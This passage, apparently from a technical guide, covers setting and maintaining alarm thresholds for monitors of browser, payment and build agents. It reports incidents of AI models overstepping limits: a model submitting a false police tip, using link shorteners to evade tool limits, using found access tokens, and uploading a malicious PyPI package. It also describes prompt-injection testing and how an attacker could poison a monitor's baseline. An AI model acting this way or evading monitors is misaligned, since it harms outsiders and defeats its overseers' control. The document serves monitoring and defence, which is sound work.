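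There is some evidence on attacks outside ordinary coding. Some of the 720 prompt injections that failed against auto mode were in tasks where the agent worked a browser through screenshots. But the testers used their own connection between Claude Code and the browser, and didn't test the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension. For the extension, Anthropic reports that no attack from its original test set succeeded against three recent models in Cowork, another of its apps, even without the extra safeguards. This suggests the models resist those attacks, but it doesn't show how well the classifier catches attacks that would otherwise succeed, or how much harmless browsing it blocks.

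The missing false-alarm rate matters to users. With 12 independent checks per task, a rate of 0.4% per check would interrupt about 5% of harmless browser tasks, while a rate of 4% would interrupt about 39%. A browser agent also can't always finish a task another way after the monitor blocks an action, for instance when the user wants to buy a particular ticket from a particular site.

Anthropic can also correct a poor fit much more easily than most operators, because its many users let it collect harmless examples within hours. A small company that copied the decision would be unsure of the fit for longer.

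### When a borrowed threshold is defensible

A company can defend a borrowed threshold as a temporary choice if the monitor, its inputs and the alarm unit are unchanged and it has recalculated the budget for the new agent. The old examples should come from real work, and staff should have run at least some known harmful tasks in the new setting to confirm that they score above the threshold. The company should also write down in advance what would make it abandon the threshold, such as eight alarms in the first 300 tasks, and a date by which it will replace the threshold regardless.

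A coding agent's threshold is most likely to work for a build agent that takes over jobs from the coding agent and uses the same tools and monitor. It is least likely to work for a payment agent, because a payment agent's ordinary work looks like the harm a coding monitor is meant to catch.

As with any threshold set on thin evidence, the company should be more cautious if an alarm stops customers' tasks than if it only sends them to reviewers. It can start with alarms that only trigger review, or set a higher threshold and accept that the monitor will miss more problems.

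Borrowing a threshold is least useful to an operator with very little traffic, who can review every task. A busy operator with varied tasks needs a borrowed threshold for only a few hours. Borrowing is most tempting for an operator that wants to block actions automatically from the first task, but that is also when a wrong threshold does the most harm.

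## Building a baseline from live activity

A company that launches with a guessed or borrowed threshold should replace it with one computed from its own agent's activity. It can collect that activity in shadow mode, where the monitor scores live tasks but nobody acts on the scores. Some products offer this as a setting. For example, Google Cloud's Model Armor, which screens language model prompts and responses, has an inspect-only mode that takes no action on requests.

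### From shadow mode to alarms

In the running example, the monitor scores every action from the first task, using the same inputs it will have later. The company stores each task's highest score, the customer, the time, the versions of the agent and the monitor, and enough of the record to score the task again. Staff read the 20 highest-scoring tasks each day. They look for harm, and for harmless patterns that repeatedly score high and would cause false alarms.

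After one day the company has 2,000 scores. If the tasks are harmless and independent, setting the threshold at the 13th-highest score keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence. The company can then switch on alarms in stages. At first, alarms only send tasks to reviewers. Later they pause tasks for a small share of customers, and finally for everyone.

Scores recorded in shadow mode can differ from scores recorded once alarms block actions, because a blocked agent tries other routes and the monitor scores those too. In the factory monitor that Arunkumar and colleagues tested, rejections also affect later scores. The company therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate again at each stage.

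A company can also release the agent itself in stages. If 1% of customers get it first, the agent handles about 20 tasks a day, and reviewers can read them all and label about 300 in 15 days. But the first customers are often volunteers or staff, whose tasks may differ from other customers'.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small deployment of this kind. Wu, an independent researcher, built a monitor for an agent system that produces daily reports. The monitor looks for internal errors that the system has turned into fluent but false text. On its first live run, it flagged a harmless star-rating field shared by about ten sources, a mistake that would have caused a false alarm every day. Wu fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

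Before reading those results, Wu had written down three conditions for switching the alarms on. Any pattern of repeated false alarms had to be fixed, the monitor had to cost almost nothing on quiet days, and it needed either a confirmed detection or a clean record. A monitor that detects nothing would also have a clean record, so Wu partly guards against this by running each rule on a known past failure, then disabling the rule to check that the failure goes undetected.

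There were no alarms in the 12 observed days after the switch either. Wu reports the precision as undefined rather than 100%. Even 26 days without an alarm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with alarms on up to one day in nine.

The switch out of shadow mode nearly failed because the program that launched the monitor never loaded the setting that turned alarms on. Wu found this before the switch, but on the first day afterwards the monitor's verdicts still couldn't lower quality scores as intended. An operator can catch such faults by running a known harmful task straight after the switch and checking that the alarm reaches a reviewer.

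### Learning periods in commercial products

Many commercial anomaly detectors have a learning period, a built-in version of shadow mode during which they raise few or no alarms of certain kinds. The table draws on StepSecurity's *Baseline*, AWS's *GuardDuty RDS Protection*, Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* and *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*, and related pages from the same companies.

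| Product | Normal behaviour it measures | Learning period |
|---|---|---|
| StepSecurity, on GitHub | Network addresses a build job contacts | 100 runs by default |
| StepSecurity, on Azure DevOps | The same | At least 40 runs |
| AWS GuardDuty | Logins and queries on a database | Up to two weeks |
| Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps | A user's usual locations | Seven days |
| Microsoft Entra, atypical travel | A user's sign-ins | 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first |
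| Microsoft Azure Monitor | Measurements such as error rates | Three days and at least 30 samples |

These lengths are product defaults and carry no statistical guarantee. StepSecurity uses different lengths for the same kind of monitoring on two platforms, and lets GitHub customers choose anything from 1 to 1,000 runs.

Some of the periods are measured in events and others in days, and an operator needs both. The company can collect enough tasks for a 1% threshold in its first few hours, but if it launches on a Monday morning, those tasks will include no weekend shopping or month-end bills. Azure Monitor needs at least three weeks of data to detect weekly patterns. For AI agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of behaviour. The company could set a provisional threshold on the first day and recompute it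 after a full week and again after a month.

A learning period can also restart for every new database or user. If the company gave each customer a separate baseline, every new customer would start without one. A shared baseline avoids this, but it can't show that an errand is normal for one customer and strange for another.

Operators can sometimes use alerts before a baseline is complete. Microsoft Defender for Identity, which looks for attacks on user accounts, normally holds back certain alerts until a learning period ends. Customers can lower the thresholds for these alerts so that they start immediately, but they then flag more legitimate activity. A test mode does this for all the adjustable alerts at once, for at most 60 days.

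### Protection while alarms are silent

An attack can come during the learning period, so the operator needs protection that doesn't depend on a baseline, such as approval rules, narrow permissions and lists of forbidden destinations. StepSecurity blocks addresses linked to active attacks even for customers who have set its product to observe only.

Customers of StepSecurity's Harden-Runner can add their own list of addresses that no build job should contact, such as public paste sites. StepSecurity added this option because the stricter approach, allowing only approved addresses, makes builds fail when the list is incomplete, so many teams leave the product in observation mode for months (Kumar, 2026, *Introducing deny list egress policies for Harden-Runner*).

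A deny list stops only what somebody thought to put on it. It also can't stop an attack through an address the operator needs. Kumar cites malware that stole passwords and published them on GitHub, a site few software teams could block.

Simple fixed alarms can cover the most obvious failures. FSI-AgentGov's *Alert Tuning Guide*, from an open project on governing AI agents in finance, suggests temporary alerts, such as one for an error rate above 10%, until learned thresholds replace them.

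Once the company has a threshold, it can apply the threshold to the stored scores from the silent days. This check is too late to stop a payment, but it may reveal a customer whose password the agent leaked.

### When the baseline contains harm

A quantile of live scores treats the whole sample as harmless. Suppose a share ε of it is harmful and these tasks have the highest scores. The company sets the threshold so that a share α of the whole sample scores above it. If ε is smaller than α, the harmful tasks take up ε of that space and leave α − ε for harmless ones. Harmless tasks make up 1 − ε of the sample, so their false-alarm rate is:

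(α − ε) / (1 − ε)

If the false alarm budget is 1% and 0.5% of tasks are harmful, the actual false alarm rate is 0.5025%. In a sample of 2,000 tasks, 20 score above the threshold. Ten of those are harmful, and the other ten come from the 1,990 harmless tasks. The company would get about half the false alarms it has time for, and would miss any later harmful task that scores between this threshold and the correct one.

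Once ε reaches α, the threshold rises into the range of the harmful scores. If a planted web page hijacks 50 of the 2,000 tasks on the first day, the 20 highest scores all come from hijacked tasks, and the other 30 hijacked tasks count as normal. The same attack the next day would raise only 20 alarms.

If 1 in 10,000 tasks is harmful, as the company assumes, contamination lowers the false-alarm rate only from 1% to 0.99%. But if the threshold is the highest score in a sample of 299 tasks, a single harmful task can determine it. The chance that such a sample contains at least one harmful task is 3% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 26% at 1 in 1,000.

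Harmful tasks that score low have the opposite effect, but it is tiny. If all of the harmful 0.5% scored below the threshold, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 1.005%. The main danger of a contaminated baseline is therefore that the operator will miss harmful tasks rather than get extra alarms.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect on six image collections, each with a budget of 1%, and compared three ways of handling a contaminated calibration set. The figures are average false-alarm rates.

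| Share of the sample that is contaminated | Leave it as it is | Remove that share from the top | Label the 50 highest scores and remove only the true outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The untreated detection rates are above the zero that the formula gives because some outliers scored no higher than ordinary images. Removing the highest scores without checking them works poorly, since it also removes harmless examples and makes the threshold too low. Labelling the 50 highest scores worked much better. At 3% contamination, it raised detection by about half compared with leaving the sample untreated.

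The company already does something similar when staff read the 20 highest-scoring tasks. Bashari and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee for labelling up to α(n + 1) of n examples, which is 20 for a day's 2,000 tasks at a 1% budget. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples. It also assumes correct labels, so if a reviewer dismisses a real attack, that attack stays in the baseline.

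Some contamination comes from ordinary faults. According to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), long outages used to distort Azure Monitor's thresholds long afterwards, until the company began removing the outage data automatically. Wu found that automated tests had been adding invented failures to the monitor's live record about three times a day for two months. Marking test runs when they start would have made them easy to exclude.

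### Drift and deliberate distortion

Normal behaviour changes as customers find new uses for an agent. AWS warns that a baseline fixed at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal, and recommends a rolling window. The window should move weekly for an agent that is still changing and monthly or less often for a stable one.

A rolling window also absorbs harmful change that comes slowly enough, because each week's activity becomes part of the next week's normal. Someone who can submit tasks can exploit this. In the running example, 20 unusual but harmless tasks a day would fill the top 1% and push the threshold above every ordinary task.

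The company can make this harder by counting each customer only once in the calibration set and by keeping a reviewed sample from an earlier period for comparison. If the new threshold would flag far fewer of the old tasks than before, someone should find out why before using it. StepSecurity's changelog helps with such checks by listing every address added to a baseline, with a link to the run that introduced it.

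The company can also make the threshold too low by leaving every task that raised an alarm, including false alarms, out of the next calibration set. If the first threshold flags 1% of harmless tasks, the next also flags the highest-scoring 1% of those that remain, or about 2% in total. After ten rounds, the false-alarm rate is 9.6%. The company should remove only tasks that reviewers have confirmed as harmful.

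### A random audit

Reviewers who read only the highest-scoring tasks will miss harm that the monitor scores low. To look for such harm, the company sets aside five of its 20 daily reviews for tasks chosen at random. That leaves 15 reviews for the highest-scoring tasks, so nobody reads those ranked 16th to 20th. Reviewers should not know which tasks were chosen at random, because they may read them less carefully.

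After 60 days, the audit has produced 300 labelled tasks. If all of them are harmless and independent, they are just enough to certify a 1% threshold at 95% confidence. Random selection makes the sample representative of those 60 days even when customers repeat the same tasks, but the next 60 days may be different.

The audit provides much less evidence about the base rate. Finding no harm in 300 tasks shows only that fewer than about 1% of tasks are harmful, at 95% confidence. The company assumes a rate 100 times lower, or 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the audit would still have a 74% chance of finding no harm. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would require auditing about 30,000 tasks without finding harm, which would take more than 16 years at five a day.

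Even so, the audit would almost certainly uncover a common failure. If the agent mishandled 2% of tasks in a way the monitor couldn't detect, a random sample of 300 tasks would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one case. The audit is more likely to miss a short burst of failures. If an attack hijacks 50 of 2,000 tasks in one day, five random reviews that day have a 12% chance of including a hijacked task.

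The company now has two possible calibration sets. The 300 audited tasks contain no known harm, but with so few, the threshold has to be their highest score, which is stricter than the company needs. The 120,000 unlabelled scores from the same period allow a much finer threshold, but the audit alone can't rule out that enough of them come from harmful tasks to raise it too far. Harmful tasks can do this only if they score near the top, so the company can set the threshold from the large sample after reviewing the highest-scoring tasks by hand and removing any harmful ones. It can use the random audit to look for harm the monitor misses.

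### Substitutes for live activity

Before launch, an operator can only score imitations of harmless activity.

Staff can script harmless tasks and let the agent carry them out. This tests the real agent and monitor together, but people write tidy requests and often forget unusual ones. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions, real users' prompts caused far more false alarms than planned. Wu's monitor had raised no false alarms on four hand-picked legitimate outputs, but the first live run exposed the star-rating problem. Seeing no false alarms in four examples is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%.

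Logs of people doing the same work contain real customer requests, including strange ones, but don't record how an agent would carry them out. An agent may open ten pages where a person opens two, and a bank's log of a payment contains none of the text that a monitor would read. It is better to take the requests from the logs and have the agent carry them out in a test environment. Even then, the test websites are copies that lack the pop-ups, failed logins and changed prices of real browsing.

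A language model can generate thousands of tasks and play the customers. The number overstates their variety if most of the tasks are variations on a few ideas. Generated text may also get unusually low scores from a monitor based on a similar model. Wu cites research showing that language models acting as judges favour their own writing.

All three leave out the rare, untidy tasks that score highest among harmless ones, and the threshold has to be set in that range. A threshold set from imitations will probably be too low and cause extra alarms in the first hours. Imitations are more useful for finding faults before launch, such as tied scores, missing inputs or a routine action that always triggers an alarm.

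### When to recalibrate

A change to the agent's model, tools or users, or to the monitor, can suddenly make a threshold wrong, and the fix depends on which of these changed.

If only the monitor is new, the company can run it on the stored records and compute a new threshold the same day. If the agent has a new model or tool, the old records no longer represent its behaviour. The company can run stored requests through the new version in a test environment to set a provisional threshold, then release that version to a few customers in shadow mode. If the agent has only gained a new group of users, the old records still apply to the old group, but the company needs a separate sample for the new one.

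Recording versions with every score makes these cases easier to tell apart. AWS recommends comparing the dates of anomalies with the dates of model and configuration changes, and FSI-AgentGov advises rebuilding baselines after major platform changes. A provider can also update a model without the company changing anything, so the company needs a check that runs continuously.

### Why repeated adjustment weakens a guarantee

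A 95% guarantee covers one threshold, computed once by a method chosen beforehand. In practice, operators adjust thresholds repeatedly. Ping Identity's *Tune thresholds for false positives* (2024) recommends raising a threshold slowly after false alarms and checking the result each time until the problem is gone. This is sensible maintenance, but the final threshold no longer has the original guarantee, because the operator stops when the results look good.

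Suppose the company tries ten wordings of the monitor's prompt, each with a false-alarm rate just above 1%. Each wording has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no alarms on 299 harmless tasks. If the company tests each wording on fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Waiting for a period without new behaviour has the same effect. StepSecurity labels an unstable build job "stable" after 50 runs in a row without a new address. If a job contacts a new address in 5% of its runs, any particular 50 runs have only an 8% chance of including no new address. But the product keeps checking until such a streak occurs, so it would label the job "stable" after about 240 runs on average.

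The simplest protection is to choose the prompt and threshold on one set of tasks and test them once on another. If the company plans ten tests, it can also divide its 5% risk of error among them. Each test then needs 528 harmless tasks instead of 299, which is still less than a day's traffic.

### Checks that allow repeated looks

Sequential methods let an operator check after every task without losing the guarantee. To test whether the false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to about 3%, the company can keep a running number that starts at 1. The company multiplies the number by 3 after each false alarm and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after each harmless task that raises no alarm. If the true rate is at most 1%, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the company watches. If the true rate is 3%, the number reaches 20 after about 230 tasks, or less than three hours.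 The test has no fixed end, unlike a count of alarms in the first 300 tasks.

The guarantee holds only if the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 1%, whatever has happened before. One customer can break that condition by repeating an errand that triggers the monitor.

Long quiet periods also make the number very small, so a later change takes a long time to show. A variant called CUSUM keeps the number from falling below 1. False warnings will then happen eventually, but the company can choose how often. With the limit set at 60,000 instead of 20, false warnings are at least 30 days apart on average, and a rise to 3% takes about ten hours to detect.

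*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that works for any error rate. The operator computes an upper limit on the normal error rate from labelled examples. After launch, the operator keeps labelling some live cases, computes a lower limit on the average error rate so far, and warns of a harmful change when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can cap the chance of ever giving a false warning.

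This method needs many labels, so Zhang and colleagues have a model label a large number of live cases. The operator then uses a few human labels, which the random audit could supply, to estimate and correct the model's errors. The guarantee holds even if the model's labels are bad, although they then save little effort.

The method works poorly at very low error rates. With 300 labelled tasks, a simple formula that Zhang and colleagues mention puts the upper limit nearly eight percentage points above the measured rate, at 97.5% confidence. They use a tighter formula, but five audited tasks a day still include almost no harmful ones to learn from. An average over the whole deployment also reacts slowly. If the false-alarm rate jumps from 1% to 5% after 60 days, the average takes another 20 days to reach 2%.

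For a new operator, a fixed threshold and a simple running check are probably enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical frameworks and found that a single calibrated threshold was simple and effective. It also warns that the quality of the signal limits how well such a monitor can perform, and that recalibration does not improve the signal.

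## Browser, financial and build-pipeline agents compared

How long an operator has to rely on provisional rules depends on the agent's work. A build-pipeline agent repeats the same jobs and logs each one, so its operator may have a usable baseline within days. A browser agent keeps visiting websites that did not come up in earlier tasks. A payment agent can produce thousands of scores in a week, but its operator may wait months to learn which payments were fraudulent.

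### Tasks and sites in the browser

For a browser agent, the most useful alarm unit is a single user request, measured from the first page the agent opens to its final answer. If a user wants a price checked every morning, each check should count as a separate task, because an alarm would stop only that day's check.

A browser agent's harmless tasks vary with what users want and which sites it visits. Gao's test covered a single application and still had too few independent templates to set a threshold. A general browser agent can't have a separate threshold for every site, because each threshold needs 299 harmless tasks at a 1% budget and 95% confidence. In the running example, a site that receives 1% of the company's 2,000 daily tasks would reach 299 in 15 days, but a site that one customer uses once a day would take ten months. The company has to pool its sites under one threshold and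 accept that some will cause more false alarms than others.

A browser agent's first day of tasks can be used to estimate how often it will visit new sites. Suppose each task uses one site, and 400 of the first day's 2,000 tasks took place on sites that appeared only once. Then about 20% of the next day's tasks will be on sites the agent didn't visit on the first day. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. New sites don't in themselves make a threshold based on the first day wrong, because that day's sites were new too. But a list of trusted sites drawn up after the first day would be missing the sites used in about a fifth of the next day's tasks.

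Logs of people's browsing are a poor substitute for a baseline. They lack the page text that a monitor reads, and they lack actions that only an agent would take, such as the one behind an incident in July 2026.

### A false tip to the police

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that contained a form for sending tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

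Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the false tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached the police. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

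A monitor given only the final click could not have distinguished the tip from a newsletter subscription. With the page text, it could have identified the form as a police form. To detect that the tip was false, it would also have needed the agent's earlier steps, which included no sighting of anyone.

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The others include running commands on a server through a software flaw, reaching data that required an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on the agent's page-fetching tool. Bot Mutiny describes one case in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. Reading a settings file and querying a server are both routine,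 so a monitor that scores each action separately might give both low scores.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. If that explanation is right, harmful actions will be more common in tasks where something has already gone wrong, such as a page that won't load. An operator could add failed steps to the monitor's input, though many also occur in harmless tasks.

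### How long browser errors stay hidden

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Nobody outside Anthropic was likely to discover the cause sooner, because the police had an anonymous message in a spam folder and no user had asked for the tip or expected a result.

Another case took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August Anthropic found the fourth incident there, dating from January.

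Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An operator with stored records can run the same two-stage search whenever it learns of a new kind of harm, even without a benign baseline.

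The two searches also show how much a base rate depends on the activity counted. The narrower search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, about 1 in 47,000, while the wider one found four in 481 million, about 1 in 120 million. The wider search added a huge amount of other work, but all four incidents came from cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic had told the models in those tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Neither rate is a good estimate for customers who use a browser agent to shop.

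### A first policy for a browser agent

Anthropic's published response relies heavily on preventing actions. It has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also deployed a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. Anthropic says that when the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a customer's booking halfway can do much more harm than ending a test early.

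Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked all the described cases in tests. Anthropic already knew those cases when it built the tooling, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect new ones. Anthropic has published no figure for how often the tooling blocks harmless actions.

The rest of this policy is a proposal based on the earlier calculations, not an established practice. The company in the running example should ask the customer before the agent sends anything to an outsider, whether by form, message or purchase. The browser software should enforce this rule, because a model may submit a form even when it is supposed to stop. If the customer is unavailable, the software should block the action.

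If one task in four sends something to an outsider, this rule will produce 500 requests a day, far more than the company's reviewers can handle. If the requests go to 1,000 customers instead, each will get one every other day, which is unlikely to cause fatigue. But people can approve dangerous actions even when they aren't tired, as Anthropic's testers did, so each request should show the recipient and the exact text in plain language. A customer who sees an invented witness statement addressed to the police has a good chance of stopping it. Human browsing logs show how often people submit forms, so the company can use them to estimate the number of requests before launch.

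At first, the company should use the monitor's score only to choose which tasks reviewers read. It can review the 15 highest-scoring tasks and five random ones each day while it runs automatic blocking in shadow mode, which records what would have been blocked without stopping anything. It can set a provisional threshold on the first day but should wait at least a month before letting it stop tasks. The calibration set should include only one task per customer. The five random reviews have only a 0.25% chance of catching a single false tip among a day's 2,000 tasks.

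The weakest assumption is that future harmless tasks will resemble the first ones. A new group of customers or a popular new use for the agent can change the mix of sites within days. The company should therefore track the share of alarms that come from sites it hasn't seen before. If that share rises while the number of new sites stays the same, harmless activity on the new sites may be scoring higher than before, or some of those sites may be attacking the agent.

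### How banks test their thresholds

Banks have long set thresholds for payments, mostly to detect money laundering and fraud. A typical money-laundering rule flags customers who deposit more than a set amount of cash within a set number of days. To choose the amount, a bank can look at the past deposits of similar customers and pick a value that few of those customers exceeded. This applies the quantile recipe to sums of money instead of suspicion scores.

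Staff then review sample cases from both sides of the threshold. In above-the-line testing, they look at cases that only just triggered the rule. If almost none are suspicious, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. In below-the-line testing, they look at cases that fell just short of the threshold, which may be too high if some of these are suspicious. Below-the-line testing provides evidence about missed cases, which an operator can't get from a benign baseline alone.

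Reviewing tasks just below the alarm threshold is a useful test only if there are enough suspicious cases to find. Suppose the company reviews the 20 highest-scoring tasks each day and, for one month, also reviews the next 20. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about six tasks that month are harmful. If 5% of harmful tasks are among the 600 extra reviews, the company would find 0.3 of them on average, which gives it about a one in four chance of finding any. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is low enough. Banks can learn more from the same test because their investigators look for activity suspicious enough to report to the authorities, which is much more common than proven crime.

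The test also covers only a narrow band of scores, so it misses harmful tasks that score far below the threshold, which a random sample or a set of planted cases can reveal.

Regulators expect banks to be able to defend their thresholds. Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the institutions it covers to document their transaction-monitoring thresholds and to test the monitoring before and after launch. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued model risk guidance that asked banks to have independent staff challenge a model's assumptions and compare its outputs with real outcomes. Where a lack of data prevented this, the regulators asked banks to pay more attention to the model's limitations and to make senior managers aware of them. The operator of a new payment agent lacks this data on the first day.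 A written account of what the operator can't yet show about the threshold would be a reasonable substitute for the missing comparison.

### Payments by people and payments by agents

The alarm unit for a payment agent should be one customer instruction and all the payments it causes. If a customer asks the agent to rebalance a portfolio, the agent may place 30 trades, and counting each separately would turn one decision into 30 alarms. A standing instruction, such as moving idle cash every Friday, should count as a new task each time it runs.

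Banks also have new customers without any history, and often compare them with their peers. A bank compares a new café's deposits with those of other cafés, taking into account what the owner said when opening the account. It can similarly use payment agents' permissions to group those that pay household bills separately from those that trade shares, and compare each agent with others doing the same job. The first agents of each kind still have no peers, and each group needs its own 299 harmless tasks to set a 1% threshold.

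People's payments are a poor model for an agent's because the two can differ in ways that monitors use to detect fraud. An agent can pay bills at 3 a.m., make ten payments in a minute, and connect from a data centre instead of the customer's phone. A monitor tuned on people's payments may flag all of this. It may also miss problems, because an agent that has fallen for a scam doesn't hesitate or mistype a password as a frightened customer might.

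Many agents can also react to the same event at once. Suppose a bank cuts its savings rate and 500 customers' agents respond in the same hour by moving money to the same competitor. If the monitor treats large transfers to a new recipient as suspicious, one harmless event could cause 500 alarms. People would respond to the cut over days or weeks, and many would not respond at all, so records from before customers used agents would not show such a spike.

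The old records still show which recipients other customers have reported as fraudulent, what an electricity bill usually costs, and whom a customer has paid before. An operator can use them to check recipients and amounts from the first day, but should build a new baseline for timing, speed and the device used.

### Waiting for fraud reports

Payments are hard to reverse once the money has moved on, as the 9% recovery rate in Brazil's Pix system shows. Payment errors are also slow to come to light. An American customer has 60 days after receiving a statement to report an unauthorised electronic transfer without risking liability for later ones. In the UK, people tricked into making certain bank transfers have at least 13 months to claim their money back. A customer may never report a smaller error, such as an agent paying slightly too much for insurance.

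Suppose the company's 2,000 daily tasks were payments and 1 in 10,000 was fraudulent. There would be about six frauds in the first month. If half of victims reported within 30 days, and half of the remainder in each further 30 days, the company would know of only about two of these frauds at the end of the month and about five two months later. An operator who estimated the base rate from reports at the end of the first month would get less than a third of the true figure.

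At such a low base rate, unreported frauds hardly affect a threshold set from a large sample. A greater problem is that the company can't tell whether the monitor detects fraud. After one month, the company knows of only two cases, too few to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 30%. Blocking payments makes detection harder to measure, because customers don't report fraud on payments that never went through. A customer may confirm that a blocked payment was wrong, but one who has been deceived may insist that it was right.

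### A first policy for a payment agent

Banks have published ways to test a threshold, but they developed them for human customers. The following policy is a proposal for agents.

At launch, the agent should pay only recipients the customer has paid before, up to a daily limit the customer sets. Any payment to a new recipient, or any that would exceed the limit, should require approval on a screen that shows the recipient's name, the amount and the bill or message behind the payment. Changes to an existing recipient's account details should also require approval, since a forged message could otherwise redirect a payment meant for that recipient.

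If the payment system allows a delay, the company should hold the highest-scoring payments until a reviewer has read them. It should hold no more than reviewers can clear in time, or it will either delay honest payments or release held ones unread.

Staff can measure detection without waiting for real fraud by sending the agent forged invoices in a test environment. If the monitor flags 24 of 30 independent forgeries, its detection rate on such cases is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. This estimate is probably too high, because criminals may write better forgeries than staff do. Staff should also include cases in which the agent has been persuaded to pay the wrong person for a real debt.

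The premise that fraudulent payments score higher than honest ones is the weakest, because paying a forged invoice can look just like paying a real one. The company should set its limits as if the monitor detected nothing, then relax them as planted cases and real reports provide evidence that it works.

### Build jobs repeat

The alarm unit is easier to define in a build pipeline, because an event such as a code change starts a job and the system records when the job begins and ends. Releases need a separate count, because one release can affect far more people than the job that produced it.

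The jobs are also repetitive, which makes the independence problem less serious than it is for browser tasks. Suppose an agent runs 12 kinds of job a total of 300 times a day. If the company wants a threshold only for these jobs in their usual proportions, it can count each run as an independent example, provided that the runs don't share a cause such as the same faulty code change. One day then gives it enough runs for a 1% threshold at 95% confidence. For a threshold that also covers new kinds of job, the company has only 12 independent examples.

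A false alarm on an ordinary build usually costs only a delay, because staff can run the job again. Publishing a release, changing a live system and exposing a password are hard to undo. A release can also spread fast. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 built a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site for Python packages, treating this as part of a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

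The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reports that PyPI's own security systems eventually removed the package. The model had first reasoned, correctly, that publishing it was "NOT okay", but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A monitor reading this reasoning would have found a clear warning, but also an excuse that might have led it to approve the upload.

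Removing a malicious package from PyPI doesn't always end the harm. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, a 2023 study of 4,669 malicious package files, found that over 72% of the reported malicious packages remained on mirror sites, which keep copies of PyPI, for an extended period after their discovery. Other packages go unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) describes one that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service, was available from March 2021 to November 2024, and was downloaded 37,100 times. Operators can see within minutes that a build has failed, but they get no such sign from a malicious release that works as advertised.

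### What package scanners achieve

Programs that scan packages for malicious code have an advantage over agent monitors because researchers have measured the scanners' errors on live traffic. Scanners judge code, not an agent's behaviour, so an operator can't reuse their thresholds for an agent monitor but can use a scanner to check what the agent is about to release.

The people who run PyPI will accept very few false alarms. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two members of its maintainer community and one academic researcher. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 releases and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. They were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on reports, at roughly a minute each, so the real cases alone would fill that time.

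The maintainers therefore considered even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% too high, although it would add only about two false alarms a week. They wanted at most 0.001%, or about one false alarm every five weeks, for scans that run after publication, and an even lower rate for scans that block a release. They were willing to miss many attacks in exchange, since they mainly wanted to remove frequent, low-effort malware. Three interviews are a small sample, but Vu and colleagues note that fewer than ten people were directly involved in scanning PyPI.

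The tested scanners fell far short of this standard. Each used fixed rules, such as flagging code that opens a network connection during installation. They raised at least one alarm on 15% to 97% of harmless packages, depending on the tool and the files it examined. Requiring more matches before raising an alarm reduced false alarms but also missed more malicious packages. PyPI had introduced its own malware checks in 2020 and disabled them two years later. It relied on outside researchers, who ran their own scanners, discarded the false alarms and reported the rest.

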